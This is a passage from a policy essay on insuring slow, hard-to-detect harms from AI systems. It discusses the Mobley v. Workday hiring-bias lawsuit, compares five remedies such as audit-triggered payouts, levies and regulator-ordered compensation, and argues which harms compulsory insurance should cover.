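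Legal protection against discrimination has gaps. EU equality directives prohibit race and sex discrimination in access to services, but they cover age, religion and disability mainly at work. Each country also decides what compensation victims can get. In Britain, a court that finds unintended indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards damages. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, discrimination alone does not make a software developer liable.

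### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard such a case is to prove. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software company Workday, and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023. In the terms used for Lindal, Workday is the developer and the employers are the operators.

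Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs say Workday trained its AI on data about employers' existing staff, and that the AI could therefore reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

The court dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, the court allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge then provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue together. The judge found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen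 applicants.

HR Dive reports that Workday also challenged the age claim in January 2026, arguing that federal age discrimination law protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, and that two federal appeals courts have agreed with this reading. In June, the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss the case, but the law firm Duane Morris notes that the ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

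In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's main arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened them at all.
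- The plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Each employer configured the tools differently and decided for itself whom to reject.

The court has not accepted any of these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. But they show that an operator needs to log which applicants the AI scored and lawfully record their ages. Without those records, neither side in such a dispute can establish whether the AI treated older people worse.

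The hearing matters to insurers because it could determine the size of the claim. If applicants have to sue individually, most won't, and the insurer of a company like Workday would pay little. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. If one million class members each won $400, the company would owe $400 million.

### Five ways to pay for slow harm

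The simplest change is to set a separate coverage limit for slow harms. Lindal's insurer could cover up to €3 million in discrimination claims, with one deductible for the whole period of harm. The insurer would know the most it could lose on these claims, and they could not use up the €100 million meant for fires. But customers would get nothing unless someone noticed the gap and brought a claim.

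A long reporting period gives people more time to notice harm. A claims-made policy could accept claims for ten years after it ended, provided the harm happened before the policy ended. The insurer would have to hold money for those ten years and would charge for doing so. The extra charge is worth paying if the harm is a slow illness, but the longer period helps much less with discrimination that would still go unnoticed after ten years.

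A policy can pay out on the result of an audit instead of a victim's complaint. An independent auditor checks the ranking every year, and the insurer pays if the auditor finds an unjustified gap between groups. Munich Re's performance cover is a partial precedent. CSIS reports that the company insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, but this covers how well the tool works, not whether it treats groups equally.

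Setting the payment would require a larger audit than detecting the gap. An auditor who sampled 9,800 customers from each group and measured a gap of exactly 0.6 percentage points could conclude only that the ranking had harmed between about 360 and 2,040 extra people, which would put the payment anywhere from €144,000 to €816,000. Using the records of all 1 million customers would narrow the range to about €419,000 to €541,000. The auditor should also choose the groups in advance, because twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

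Since nobody can identify the extra 1,200 people, the insurer could divide the €480,000 among all 5,200, who would get about €92 each. Like the vaccine fund, this would pay some people whom the bias did not harm.

A levy could pay victims when no insurer will. Since 2014 a levy on British employers' liability insurers has paid people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who cannot trace a responsible employer or its insurer. A charge of 50 cents per customer would raise €500,000 a year from Lindal, slightly more than the gap costs, but a distributor with a fair ranking would pay the same rate.

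The fifth option is to leave the harm to regulators, who can act without waiting for victims to come forward. In 2025 the British energy regulator Ofgem announced that eight suppliers would pay £5.6 million in compensation and write off up to £13 million of debt, after a review of prepayment meters installed without customers' consent. About 40,000 customers were due to benefit. The installations dated from 2022 and January 2023, so some people waited about three years.

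A regulator could also require a fixed payment of €400 for every wrongful disconnection, whatever the customer's ethnicity. Customers would then not have to prove discrimination to be compensated. With 5,200 wrongful disconnections in the minority and 16,000 among its other 800,000 customers, Lindal would owe €8.48 million a year, which would give it a strong reason to make fewer mistakes. Its error rate might still be higher for one group, so the regulator would need to keep auditing the gap.

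| Remedy | What starts the payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limit | A claim by victims | Victims seldom know they have one |
| Long reporting period | A late claim by victims | Expensive, and no help if nobody ever finds out |
| Audit trigger | An auditor's finding | Needs data on ethnicity and a precise definition of bias |
| Levy | An application to the fund | Careful operators pay for careless ones |
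| Regulator | An investigation or a fixed rule | Depends on a regulator willing and able to act |

### Whether compulsory cover should stop at acute harm

There is a good case for leaving slow harm out of the mandate. A ranking that costs customers €480,000 every year is a recurring expense, and an insurer that knew about it would charge Lindal the full €480,000 plus its own costs. Lindal can also afford to pay for the harm itself, which removes the main reason to make insurance compulsory. Six years of the bias would cost less than a twentieth of the €60 million that Lindal could lose before going bankrupt.

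An insurer also has little reason to look for harm that nobody has claimed for. If it found the gap, it might have to pay €2.38 million, whereas it would probably pay nothing if it kept quiet. A regulator doesn't have this conflict of interest and can order Lindal to change the ranking.

Supporters of wider cover have a reasonable argument for letting insurers sell it, but not for requiring Lindal to buy it. Nobody knows whether a ranking is biased until someone tests it. If one distributor in ten has a gap like Lindal's, the expected cost is €48,000 a year for each distributor, and companies ordinarily insure against this kind of risk. The insurer already examines Lindal's logs, so it could add an audit fairly cheaply. The argument for allowing the cover is stronger in countries where regulators have stopped looking for unintended discrimination.

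Some slow harms are enormous. Asbestos claims bankrupted dozens of companies. In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, changed the source of its drinking water without treating the new supply to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into homes. The main settlement came to about $626 million, of which the state paid $600 million and the city's insurance paid $20 million.

No AI was involved in Flint, but a system like Calder Water's could make a similar mistake by gradually adding too little of the chemical that protects the pipes. Calder has $200 million in assets, so it could not pay a settlement of that size. If the mandate covered only sudden accidents, Calder's insurer would not pay for a poisoning that took two years.

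The mandate should therefore depend on the kind of harm and whether the operator could pay for it, not on how quickly the harm appears. The compulsory policy should cover injury and property damage even if they take decades to appear. For discrimination that causes small financial losses, required audits and fixed payments would usually serve customers better than insurance. A company that supplies the same ranking to hundreds of operators is a harder case, because losses of $400 each could add up to more than the company owns.
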